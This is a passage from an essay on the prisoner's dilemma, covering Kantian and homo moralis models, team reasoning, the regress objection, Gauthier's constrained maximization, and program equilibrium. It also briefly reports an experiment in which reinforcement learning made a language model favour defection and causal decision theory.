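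The Kantian equilibrium can still leave someone worse off. Suppose *e* hours of fishing also tires one fisher by the equivalent of *e*²/2 fish and the other by *e*². In the ordinary equilibrium they fish for about 3.3 and 2.2 hours, with net gains of 16.1 and 9.5 fish. In the Kantian equilibrium they fish for 3 and 1.5 hours, with net gains of 18 and 9. The total is higher, but the fisher who tires faster is half a fish worse off, so she has no self-interested reason to welcome the new rule.

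The standard criticism of Roemer applies to symmetric games too. What a player would like everyone to do doesn't determine what everyone does. Binmore's answer to his mother, that he was not everybody, applies here too. If one fisher keeps to three hours, the other can catch 20.25 fish by staying for four and a half. Gold and Colman raise a related objection to virtual bargaining, a theory in which players do what they would have agreed to do if they could have negotiated. They quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and a hypothetical universal practice seems no more binding.

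Roemer can answer that his rule is meant for people who trust each other to follow it. That condition makes the rule more plausible as an account of how communities manage lakes and pastures, but it doesn't answer Binmore, because trusting the other fisher is what makes the longer day profitable.

The reference to Kant adds less support than it might seem to. Kant asked whether people could will the principle behind an action as a universal law, not which universal practice would benefit them most.

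### Homo moralis

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull make Kantian concern a matter of degree. Their *homo moralis* puts weight 1 − *k* on her own payoff and weight *k* on the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does. With *k* at 0 she is the textbook player, and with *k* at 1 she is fully Kantian. In the standard dilemma, her options are worth:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
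|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3 | 3*k* |
| **She defects** | 5 − 4*k* | 1 |

Cooperating is her best reply to a cooperator if *k* is at least 1/2, and to a defector if *k* is at least 1/3. Between those values, she does the opposite of what she expects her partner to do. She loses only 1 point by cooperating with a defector but 2 by cooperating with a cooperator, so less moral concern is needed to outweigh the first loss.

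These thresholds assume that she must either cooperate or defect. If players can randomize, everyone acting alike can also mean everyone cooperating with the same probability, and partial cooperation becomes attractive. Two players who share the same *k* then cooperate with probability (4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*) when *k* is between 1/4 and 2/3, and with certainty only when *k* is at least 2/3.

Alger and Weibull's best-known result, from 2013, concerns which values of *k* can survive natural selection. They imagine a very large population in which people meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. A few people with new preferences appear. These newcomers would almost never meet each other if pairs formed at random, but relatives and neighbors often share traits, so they may meet more often than that. Let *σ* be the probability that someone of an extremely rare type meets another person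 of that type. Alger and Weibull prove that, under some technical conditions, *homo moralis* with *k* equal to *σ* can resist invasion by any type that behaves differently.

The result therefore depends on who meets whom. If children inherit a trait at random from one parent or the other, a sibling of someone with a rare trait also has it about half the time, so *σ* is 1/2. By the formula above, siblings would cooperate two times in three. Among strangers who meet at random, *σ* is 0 and selfishness is stable. Alger and Weibull take the pattern of meetings as given, so the model doesn't show that moral people will find one another.

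Bacharach thought that team reasoning had evolved through competition between groups. Gold reports that Sugden doubts whether the conditions for that kind of selection ever held, though she points out that neither man's theory depends on the answer. New Statesman (2020) rejects the view that evolution must favor individual reasoning, arguing that the processes behind altruistic desires could also have produced ways of deciding that put whole groups first. This is a fair reply to the claim that team reasoning could not have evolved, but a disposition that evolved because it helped our ancestors' genes may still leave Tanya worse off when the prisoner in the next cell is a stranger.

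*Homo moralis* also fails the first test from section 1 for resolving the dilemma, which was to leave the payoffs unchanged. Her moral concern is one of her preferences, so the payoffs must include it. Once they do, a player with *k* above 1/2 who must choose one act or the other no longer does better by defecting.

### Has team reasoning changed the payoffs too?

Binmore would say the same of team reasoners. Gold and Sugden quote his verdict that rational cooperation in the dilemma requires "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". They agree that a team reasoner acts on different numbers from those in the table, but they think the table is still correct about what each player wants to achieve as an individual. A team reasoner acts instead on what the pair wants to achieve.

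In *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, Duijf (2021) constructs individual preferences that lead to the same choices as team reasoning, by supposing that people care about the group actions they take part in, not only about outcomes. He thus disagrees with team reasoning theorists, who have generally held that no credible change to individual payoffs could produce the same behavior as team reasoning. He also proves that a large class of more familiar preferences, including models of fairness, allows choices that team reasoning rules out.

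Duijf's construction weakens the argument that only a group agent could explain Hi-Lo. It doesn't show that team reasoners have these preferences, since two processes can lead to the same choices. But it gives Binmore a way to redescribe any team reasoner as an individual playing some other game, and no one could prove him wrong from her choices alone.

### Why an individual should count herself a member

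Even if the payoffs stay the same, team reasoning shows what a person should do only once she thinks of herself as part of the team. Tanya can accept every step of Gold and Sugden's argument and still ask why she should identify with a pair that includes Cinque.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought individuals could answer this question for themselves. A person can see that her group could bring about results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma if acting alone means both players defect. But Tanya's favorite outcome is the one in which Cinque thinks as a team member and she doesn't.

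*Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) examines Hurley's argument and concludes that individuals will often do better by reasoning as individuals. It also identifies a more general problem: the conditions that make team reasoning rational for a team's members also make it unnecessary to join the team. In Hi-Lo, for example, if Row has good reason to expect Column to choose high, she can choose high for her own sake. If she has no such reason, it is unclear why she should trust him to act as a teammate. Assurance creates a further difficulty for Hurley in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is assured that the other will cooperate also knows that she could safely exploit him.

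Bacharach argues that an involuntary psychological process leads a player to see the game as "our" problem or "my" problem before any reasoning starts, so nobody decides to join a team. Cooperating is rational under the first frame and defecting under the second. As with the duck-rabbit drawing, which can be seen as either animal, it makes no sense to ask which frame is right.

This explains well how two sensible people can disagree about the game. It is less helpful to someone who can see both frames, as anyone who has followed the debate can, and who may well want to know which to act on. Gold mentions an extension by Alessandra Smerilli in which players weigh the results of individual reasoning against those of team reasoning, but Bacharach's own theory does not allow for that kind of deliberation.

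Another reply is to question why the individual should have any special authority. Gold and Colman point out that a person over time is also a kind of team. The self who sets an alarm at night and the self who turns it off in the morning want different things, and only one of them chooses at any moment. Most people think the morning self should still do its part in the person's longer plans. If a momentary self can have reason to serve the whole person, an individual might also have reason to serve a team.

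The comparison challenges the assumption that self-interest is the obvious starting point, but it shows only that individual reasoning needs a defense as much as team reasoning does. Tanya can reasonably treat her relationship to her later selves differently from her relationship to Cinque, because her later selves will live with what she does now, while she will never receive any of Cinque's payoff.

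Gold and Colman themselves doubt that anyone will find a purely instrumental argument for identifying with a group. Instrumental reasoning is about how to achieve an agent's goals, so it can't begin until it is settled whose goals they are. They think any defense of group identification will have to be moral. One example is the philosopher Donald Regan's view that each person ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences. This gives people who already accept moral goals a reason to cooperate, but the players in the original puzzle may care only about themselves.

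Sugden's version leaves room for a decision, because his players choose whether to endorse team reasoning. If Tanya can make that choice, she can also compare what she would get by endorsing it or refusing, for each choice Cinque might make. Unless her endorsement affects his, this comparison has the same structure as the original dilemma.

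## The regress objection: choosing the rule is itself a dilemma

Suppose Tanya and Cinque each settle privately on a decision rule the night before they answer the prosecutor. One candidate is a collective rule, such as "do your part in whatever is best for the pair", which selects cooperation. The other is individual maximization, which selects defection. Neither prisoner can see which rule the other picks, and both follow their rules in the morning. With Tanya as Row and Cinque as Column, the payoffs are:

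| | Column adopts the collective rule | Column adopts individual maximization |
|---|---|---|
| **Row adopts the collective rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row adopts individual maximization** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of the original dilemma, because a hidden rule affects the outcome only through the act it selects. Individual maximization therefore dominates, so both players adopt it, defect, and get 1 each. According to the regress objection, recommending a collective rule only moves the dilemma from the choice of an act to the choice of a rule.

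Adding a rule for choosing rules doesn't resolve the dilemma. Suppose Row can follow either "adopt whichever rule would be best if everyone adopted it" or "adopt whichever rule gives me the highest payoff". The first leads her to the collective rule and so to cooperation, and the second leads her to individual maximization and so to defection. She therefore faces the same payoff table as before. However many levels she adds, her choices end in one of these two acts. Column sees none of her choices, so he cooperates with some probability *q* that doesn't depend on them. Her expected payoff is 3*q* if she ends up cooperating and 1 + 4*q* if she ends up defecting.

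A conditional rule such as "cooperate if Column has adopted this rule too" also fails to resolve her dilemma. She can't check whether he has adopted it, so she would have to act on a guess, and her guess doesn't affect him either.

The regress objection doesn't need an infinite series, because Row gets an answer at the first level and the same answer at every level above it. Lin describes a regress that does need one. People make every decision in some way, choosing that way is a further decision, and so on, which raises the question of when it is rational to stop. A person caught in that regress might never reach an answer.

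People have raised three complaints under this heading, and answering one may not answer the others. The *strategic* complaint is that a player gains most when others adopt the collective rule and she doesn't. The *justificatory* complaint is that nothing she now accepts gives her a reason to adopt it. The *practical* complaint is that even a player who has adopted it has no reason to follow it when she has to act.

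### Gaining from other people's rules

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, devised a clear case of the strategic complaint, which Yudkowsky (2016) discusses in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*. Ninety-nine followers of logical decision theory and one follower of causal decision theory play one-shot dilemmas against each other, and nobody knows which theory an opponent follows. The logical agents cooperate, because if one of them defected they all would. With the standard payoffs, each logical agent gets 3 from each of its 98 games against other logical agents and nothing from its game against the causal agent, for a total of 294. The causal agent defects against all 99 and gets 495.

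Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, denied that the logical agents are losing, because if one defected they all would, and each would get 99 instead of 294. This shows that they choose well given how they are linked, but someone who could choose which kind of agent to be would still prefer to be the causal agent.

Yudkowsky makes two replies. In the first, he imagines adding an agent whose version of logical decision theory differs slightly, so that it no longer sees its choice as matching the others'. That agent would defect and do as well as the causal agent, so causal decision theory can't explain the high score. This reply defends logical decision theory against its rival, but it strengthens the regress objection because it implies that any hidden player can gain by differing from the cooperators.

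His second reply is that the contest is unfair, because a logical agent faces 98 opponents who mirror it and the causal agent faces none. He compares it to a case in which a $20 bill lies in the street, and a powerful being bombed an orphanage two days ago if logical decision theory recommends picking the bill up. A logical agent leaves the bill and a causal agent takes it, but the two faced different consequences. Yudkowsky concedes that such cases refute, at least technically, the general claim that logical decision theory does well on every fair problem that causal decision theory handles and on others besides. Fairness doesn't matter to Tanya, though, because she is choosing a rule rather than judging a contest between theories, and an unfair advantage would still benefit her.

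The same difficulty arises for groups that try to change their situation rather than their reasoning. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that most political solutions to many-person dilemmas need help from many people but benefit everyone, including those who did nothing. Suppose a hundred fishers could pay for a patrol that stops overfishing. Each contribution costs the contributor 10 fish and saves 50, which all the fishers share equally, so the contributor gets back half a fish. If everyone contributes, each fisher gains 40 fish, but each does 9.5 better by not contributing. Parfit calls this a second-order dilemma, and people who benefit from enforcement without helping to provide it are often called second-order free riders.

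But the fishers' problem can be easier to solve than the prisoners'. Parfit thinks it may be small in a well-organized democracy, where people who understand the original dilemma can vote for a solution. It is harder where there is no government, as among nations trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that a solution there often needs some people who are willing to do their share even when this is worse for them on balance, and he observes that such people exist. A few of them may be able to set up an arrangement that then sustains itself. This solves what he calls the practical problem, since the group ends up better off, but it leaves the theoretical problem, since each contributor still did something worse for herself.

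### When a theory defeats itself

Some defenders of cooperation respond to the regress objection by arguing that individual maximization fails by its own standard. If everyone who follows it ends up with 1 instead of 3, a rational person should drop it. This would answer the complaint about justification, because even a selfish player would have a reason to change her rule.

Parfit examines this argument most carefully. He calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if we all follow it successfully, the aims it gives each of us will be achieved less well than if none of us had. The theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself meets this definition in a prisoner's dilemma. But it is not *individually* self-defeating there, because each person does better by following it.

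Parfit imagines a group of cooperators telling a group of defectors that cooperators are better off, even in self-interested terms. The defectors answer that each cooperator is lucky to have irrational companions, much as Lewis said of people who take one box. The cooperators have a better reply, which Parfit summarizes as "We do better, but each does worse." He accepts this reply and denies only that it refutes self-interest, which is a theory about what each person should do and doesn't imply that groups will succeed by following it.

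Parfit distinguishes *universal* theories, which apply to each person, from *collective* theories, which claim to succeed for people together. Kantian morality is both, while self-interest is only universal. He therefore rejects the inference that a theory of rationality must work when everyone follows it because it must apply to everyone. If people were choosing a single code to teach in every school, each would have a self-interested reason to vote for some version of morality. That vote would settle everyone's rule at once, which Tanya cannot do from her cell.

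Like self-interest, ordinary morality can be directly collectively self-defeating. Two parents may each be able to give their own child a small benefit or the other's child a larger one. If each puts her own child first, as ordinary morality says she should, both children do worse. Parfit holds that a moral theory can't directly defeat itself in this way if it gives everyone the same aims. *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity* (2024) disputes this, using examples to argue that every interesting form of normativity is sometimes directly collectively self-defeating. If so, collective self-defeat isn't a simple test for finding the right rule.

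The cooperators' argument therefore fails, but that doesn't show that individual maximization is correct. As Parfit says, many bad theories do not condemn themselves. The table at the start of this section compares rules by what each player gets, which is already the individual maximizer's standard. Someone who judged the two rules by the pair's total would adopt the collective rule whatever her partner did, since each cooperator adds to that total. So when the choice is hidden, each rule comes out best by its own standard. The justificatory complaint is serious for an individual maximizer who wants a reason to change, but it has no force against someone who was a team reasoner all along.

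### If similar players pick similar rules

A superrationalist can accept the table but deny that all four cells are possible. If Row and Column choose their rules by the same reasoning, they will choose the same rule. Each then gets 3 if both choose the collective rule and 1 if both choose individual maximization, so both should adopt the collective rule. She can repeat this argument at every higher level.

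This is consistent, but it makes choosing a rule pointless. If a player accepts that she and Column will match, she can apply that reasoning directly to their acts and cooperate without adopting a rule. If she rejects the reasoning for acts because she can't affect what Column does, she will also reject it for rules, because she can't affect which rule Column adopts.

Choosing between rules instead of acts can't supply a missing correlation, either. Suppose Row is an evidential decision theorist, who cooperates if a match is likely enough. If each rule prescribes a single act, two players who follow the same rule always act alike, and two who follow different rules may also act alike, so their acts match at least as often as their rules do. If Row doubts that her act is likely enough to match Column's, she has at least as much reason to doubt that her rule is.

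The regress doesn't help the critic either. The claim that individual maximization dominates in the rule-choice table assumes that Column's rule stays fixed while Row's varies, and the superrationalist has denied that assumption from the beginning. The regress can refute her only if her argument from symmetry already fails for acts, in which case the critic doesn't need the regress.

### If nobody chooses the rule

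Bacharach's team reasoner can reply that she never chose her decision rule. She saw the situation as "our" problem before she began to reason, so she never compared the payoffs of different rules. If people come to reason as a team this way, the regress can't begin.

But someone who happens to see the situation as "my" problem still gets 5 from a partner who sees it as "ours". The reply also works only if people have no influence over how they see the situation, and they usually have some. Tanya could spend the evening remembering the jobs she and Cinque have done together, or reading a game theory textbook. If she knows that the first would make her more likely to think as a team and the second less likely, she has a choice between rules after all, with the payoffs in the table.

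Sugden's players do choose, since they decide whether to endorse team reasoning. If Tanya's assurance about Cinque comes from long experience of how people like him behave, he will cooperate whether or not she endorses team reasoning this time, and she gets more by not endorsing it.

### What selection rewards

Evolution, upbringing or training may fix a player's rule instead. This too would end the regress, because the player would not need a reason to choose the rule. The question would then be which rules the process favors, rather than which rule a player should choose, and the answer depends on what each rule competes against.

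An evolutionary process that works on general ways of deciding, and not on single acts, might seem kinder to cooperation. Galeazzi (2022), in *Games with Different Decision Criteria*, models evolution this way, with types that carry one way of deciding through a whole set of games. His example has two. One is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The other is a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 3 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and hunting hare always pays 2. Three types are enough to show what can happen:

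- A *team player* cooperates in the dilemma and hunts stag.
- A *loner* defects and hunts hare.
- An *opportunist* defects and hunts stag.

Let *x* be the share of encounters that are prisoner's dilemmas, and suppose almost everyone is a team player. A team player then averages 2*x* + 3(1 − *x*), or 3 − *x*. A loner averages 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*. If fewer than half of all encounters are dilemmas, team players do better than loners, because their gains in the hunts outweigh their losses in the dilemmas. A general habit of cooperating can therefore survive even though it does worse than defecting in the dilemma.

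Team players can't survive competition from the opportunist, who averages 3 however common the dilemmas are. The opportunist is the real individual maximizer in this population, since hunting stag is the selfish choice among stag hunters. So team players last only if a creature that tells the two games apart can't easily evolve. Galeazzi quotes biologists who lend this some support, arguing that natural environments are too complex for selection to produce a separate behavior for every situation, so animals should evolve mechanisms that do well on average. But people can tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, at least when someone shows them the payoffs.

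The same distinction applies to upbringing. Parents who vote on a school curriculum choose a code for everyone's children, so self-interest favors teaching cooperation. A parent who wants only the best for her own child, and teaches him at home where nobody can see, faces the choice shown in the rule-choice table on his behalf.

An experiment on a language model shows that the result of a selection process depends heavily on what the process compares. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes how researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earn high grades. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

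For each problem, the researchers drew sixteen answers from the model and graded each by how many points it would earn on average against the other fifteen. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If eight answers cooperate, a cooperator averages −0.07 points and a defector 1.07, so the training favors defection. It does so in every mixed group, even though answers average 1 point when all sixteen cooperate and 0 when all defect.

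This training changed the model's stated views on decision theory as well as how it played. After 70 rounds, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, while 2 switched the other way.

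The researchers designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror this one so directly. They don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training with several interacting models. The experiment does show that a process that rewards each answer for beating its neighbors can teach a player to defect even if it always meets its own copy. If the researchers had instead reinforced whole groups according to their average scores, the all-cooperating groups would have been reinforced most. A selection process favors the collective rule only when the gains cooperators create go mostly to other cooperators, which is also why Alger and Weibull's result depends on who meets whom.

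### Keeping to the rule

The practical complaint is that a player who has adopted a cooperative rule, perhaps for good reason, may have no reason to follow it now. MacIntosh (1991) raises it against Gauthier in *Preference's Progress*. Suppose a player benefits from becoming disposed to cooperate, because others will see the disposition and cooperate in return. Once they have done so, the disposition's only remaining effect is to make her cooperate when defecting would give her a higher payoff. She acquired the disposition because doing so was profitable, and by the same principle she should now get rid of it.

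She might acquire a disposition that she can't get rid of. MacIntosh replies that she will then cooperate, but only because the disposition forces her to, which doesn't make cooperating rational. He proposes instead that she change her preferences so that she *wants* to cooperate with people who have suitable preferences of their own. Cooperating is then the best way to get what she wants. This would work for a person who could manage it, but it fails the first test for resolving the dilemma, because her new preferences change the payoffs.

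Parfit offers a more vivid case against inferring that an act is good because it follows a good rule. On a desert island, another man enslaves him by threatening to blow them both up, and reliably carries out his threats. Parfit supposes that he can visibly become someone who ignores threats and believes this is rational. This is a good gamble, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. Then the other man absent-mindedly threatens him over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and both die. It was rational to acquire the belief, but Parfit argues that the refusal itself was irrational, so a belief can be worth having even if it is false.

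The best-known reply to the practical complaint is *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed. A resolute person adopts the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out, even when a different act would look better if she chose afresh. In the example of Hume's farmers from section 1, if the second farmer knows that the first is resolute, he helps her today. She helps him back tomorrow, although she would gain 2 points by refusing, and each gets 3 points instead of 1. The resolute farmer does better by her own standards without any change in what she wants.

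McClennen has to reject *separability*, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. This principle is fundamental to standard game theory. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that attempts to escape the dilemma by constraining maximization either collapse into the orthodox theory or conflict with its basic concepts. A defender of resolute choice can accept the conflict and blame the orthodox concepts, since following them leaves the farmer poorer in a way she could foresee and avoid.

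Parfit's coconut case is harder to answer, because the doomed man was perfectly resolute. The most plausible response is to limit resolve to plans that still leave a person better off than if she had never adopted them. The farmer who returns her neighbor's help ends up with 3 instead of the 1 she would have had without her plan. The man who dies over a coconut would otherwise have lived, in slavery but with a life worth living. With that limit, resolute choice gives a good answer to the practical complaint.

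Resoluteness doesn't help Tanya. The farmer has a plan worth keeping because her neighbor's help depends on it, but nothing Cinque does depends on what Tanya plans the night before, so an individual maximizer in her position has no plan worth keeping.

### What the objection depends on

The regress objection defeats any argument that goes straight from "everyone would gain if all adopted this rule" to "you would gain by adopting it". It doesn't show that people who already follow a collective rule are irrational, and it works against individual maximizers only if others cannot respond to the rule a player has chosen.

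The comparison of 3*a* with 1 + 4*b* from section 4 also applies to rules. Here *a* is the probability that Column cooperates if Row adopts the collective rule, and *b* is the probability that he cooperates if she adopts individual maximization. If her choice is hidden, it can't influence him, so a causal decision theorist sets *a* equal to *b*, and individual maximization is always worth more. If he could detect her rule well enough that *a* was 0.9 and *b* was 0.2, the collective rule would be worth 2.7 and individual maximization 1.8. Even a causal decision theorist would then adopt the collective rule, because Row's choice of rule would influence what Column does.

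Extra levels can also matter once players can respond to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equilibrium at the third level of Nigel Howard's metagames in which both players get 3. One player's policy is to imitate the other's act, and the other cooperates only with someone who has that policy. If the imitator switches to always defecting, her partner defects too, and she gets 1. Hidden levels add nothing because the other player cannot respond to them.

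Others must also respond to the rule itself. Mintoff (1993) points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that Gauthier's basic argument for a cooperative disposition assumes that other people can tell which disposition a player really has. Parfit explains why a reputation for being cooperative is not enough. If Tanya could seem trustworthy without being so, Cinque would be just as likely to cooperate either way. Then *a* would again equal *b*, and her best course would be to look like a cooperator and confess.

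## Rules that others can see: constrained maximization and readable programs

Suppose Tanya and Cinque can each see which rule the other has adopted before they answer the prosecutor. A cooperative rule can then be conditional, so that its followers cooperate with anyone who has adopted the same rule and defect against everyone else. Two followers get 3 each. If a follower meets an individual maximizer, both defect and get 1 each.

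| | Column adopts the conditional rule | Column adopts individual maximization |
|---|---|---|
| **Row adopts the conditional rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row adopts individual maximization** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If these are the only two rules available, the conditional rule is never worse for Row, and it is better whenever Column has adopted it too. So she has a selfish reason to adopt it, which she lacked when rules were hidden. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if Column is an individual maximizer, Row gets 1 under either rule and gains nothing by switching alone.

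In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier used a comparison like this to argue that cooperation is rational. He distinguished *constrained maximizers*, who follow the conditional rule, from *straightforward maximizers*, the ordinary individual maximizers who always defect. In passages that Mintoff quotes, a constrained maximizer estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, then compares her expected payoff from cooperating with what she would get if nobody cooperated. If the other player cooperates with probability *c*, she compares 3*c* with 1, so she cooperates when *c* is above one third.

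### When recognition is imperfect

Gauthier knew that people can't see one another's dispositions perfectly. He described people as *translucent*, somewhere between transparent and opaque, and his model of them uses three numbers:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer takes him for one of her own kind, and he exploits her.

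In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximizer gains 2 points over mutual defection when she and another recognize each other, and loses 1 point when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains 4 points when he exploits someone. Their average payoffs are:

- Constrained maximizer: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4*rq*

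The constrained maximizer does better when 2*rp* is greater than 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives:

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must be above |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 |
| 1/10 | 6.5 |
| 1/100 | 51.5 |

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they average 1.7 and straightforward maximizers average 1.4. If only a tenth are constrained maximizers, they average 0.98 and straightforward maximizers average 1.08. The two kinds do equally well when *r*, the share of constrained maximizers, is one fifth. Constrained maximizers can therefore do better once they are common, but a few of them in a population of mostly straightforward maximizers will do badly unless they are very good at recognizing one another.

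In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refined the model to allow for accidental exploitation, which can happen when only one of two constrained maximizers recognizes the other. Suppose each has an independent 90% chance of recognizing the other. Both cooperate in 81% of their meetings, and exactly one cooperates in 18%. If those 18% were counted as mutual defection, constrained maximizers would average 2.62 with each other. Counting them as exploitation raises the average to 2.89, because the defector's 5 and the cooperator's 0 average 2.5, while mutual defection gives each player 1. If the payoff for a lone cooperator were worse, the correction could lower the average instead.

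Franssen's more serious criticism is that the argument applies only when one person enters a population whose members follow fixed rules instead of choosing rationally. Mintoff reports a similar complaint from several philosophers, who find it inconsistent to treat other people's acts as strategic but their dispositions as fixed. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they all choose.

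When everyone chooses a disposition, the choice becomes a stag hunt, in which nobody gains by switching alone from a population of either type. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximizers average 2.6 among themselves, and one who switched to straightforward maximization would get only 1.8. In a population of straightforward maximizers everyone gets 1, and someone who switched to constrained maximization would get 0.8. This is an improvement on the hidden version, in which individual maximization was always better. But Gauthier wanted to show that constrained maximization is rational, and in a stag hunt that depends on what other people do.

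### The transparent disposition fallacy

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, doubts that people can read one another's dispositions at all. Game theorists use the term *transparent disposition fallacy* for the assumption that they can. Binmore notes that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length in his book on the expression of the emotions and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists do. Binmore adds that newspapers routinely report successful deceit.

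Imitation is a better argument for Binmore's view than the newspapers. Suppose constrained maximizers recognize each other by some sign, such as an open face or a tendency to blush. Anyone who can produce the sign and then defect gets 5 from each of them, so others have a reason to imitate it. As imitators improve, *q* rises. Once *q* is more than half of *p*, straightforward maximizers do better even where nearly everyone else is a constrained maximizer. People may also get better at spotting impostors, but they aren't guaranteed to keep up.

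Even so, deceit doesn't refute Gauthier, because his formula tolerates a good deal of it. If *p* is 0.9 and half the population are constrained maximizers, they still do better as long as straightforward maximizers exploit them in fewer than 36% of their meetings. Newspapers also report frauds more often than kept promises. Gauthier needs evidence about the ratio of *p* to *q*, which may well differ between kinds of player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

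Gauthier later gave up the claim that people can't deceive each other. He suggested that what people gain from being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh what they lose by keeping promises they could have broken unnoticed. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, asks what those gains could be if an insincere promise works just as well. He allows for peace of mind and a good conscience but thinks these are too small for Gauthier's purposes, and he seems right.

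### Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Suppose Tanya's disposition is visible and Cinque will cooperate because of it. Tanya must still decide whether to stay silent. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (MacIntosh 1991) separates whether it is rational to give a credible guarantee from whether it is rational to honor it. Gauthier answers both questions at once, because he counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that was worth adopting.

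MacIntosh replies that the disposition stops being worth having once the other player has chosen. This also threatens the guarantee, because Tanya can't sincerely commit to cooperating if she knows she will have good reason to drop her disposition before she acts. If Cinque can see how she reasons, he will know this too, and her transparency will count against her.

Parfit's case of the man who dies over a coconut, described in section 6, led Gauthier to revise his view. Parfit distinguishes three principles that Gauthier might hold about when it is rational to act on a disposition:

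- **A:** when the person acquired it because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better.
- **B:** when she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better.
- **C:** when she has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now.

Gauthier first held A, and accepted that the man should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he would die. He later moved to B, which lets the man give in because becoming someone who ignores threats turned out disastrously for him. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died long ago without the disposition to ignore threats, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Acquiring it was still good for him overall, so even B implies that he should die rather than hand over the coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives in.

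C avoids this result, because the disposition now only harms the man. But under C, the conclusion Gauthier wanted no longer follows. Trustworthiness helps people while they negotiate an agreement. Once the other side has committed itself, and if nobody will notice a breach, it only harms them. In a one-shot dilemma, a visible disposition has had all its good effects by the time the player acts, so C permits her to defect.

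The limit on resolute choice suggested in section 6, that a plan should leave a person better off than if she had never adopted it, is close to B and has trouble with the same case. A defender could require a closer link between the benefit and the act. Hume's farmer received today's help in exchange for the help she owes tomorrow, while the man's earlier escape was unrelated to this coconut. Parfit can answer that only an unqualified habit of ignoring threats would have protected the man, so the two are linked after all. The farmer's case is still more persuasive, but it is hard to state a principle that separates it from the man's.

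Parfit's other main example is harder for Gauthier to accept. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it and knows what it does, realizes that threats are now useless. Before the robber leaves, the man burns his own manuscripts *because* he wants to preserve them. The burning doesn't affect the robber, who is already convinced. But the man burns them because of a state that it was in his interest to be in, so Gauthier's view implies that the burning is rational, which few people will believe.

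Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's first argument for his theory. Gauthier began from the standard theory that the rational act is the one expected to be best for oneself. He argued that believing his own theory would be best for us and is therefore rational under the standard theory. But the two theories contradict each other, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it gives us no reason to believe Gauthier's.

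In "Twenty-Five On", an essay looking back at his book, Gauthier gave up constrained maximization as he had originally defended it, but he still thought rational people would sometimes take less than they could get by maximizing directly. This position may be more honest, but it gives an individual maximizer less reason to change her mind, because it no longer starts from her own standard.

### Programs that compare code

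People can hide their dispositions or drop them at the last moment, but a computer program can do neither if its code is open to inspection and runs as written. A person who submits a program to play for her makes a single choice, before the other program has read hers, and can judge that choice by ordinary self-interest. Parfit's objection does not apply here, because she never has to carry out an act that has become bad for her.

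In this version of the dilemma, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. The players collect the usual payoffs. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

One solution is Howard's program from section 3, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Tennenholtz and the economist Preston McAfee also proposed it. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit Howard's program.

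The program also fills a gap that Mintoff describes in Gauthier's theory. If each of two constrained maximizers cooperates only when she expects the other to, each may wait for the other, and both may defect. Gauthier could instead define a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximizer, but that definition is circular because it doesn't say what she should look for. A program can check whether the other program's text matches its own. It can access its own code through a standard technique called quining, so the comparison isn't circular.

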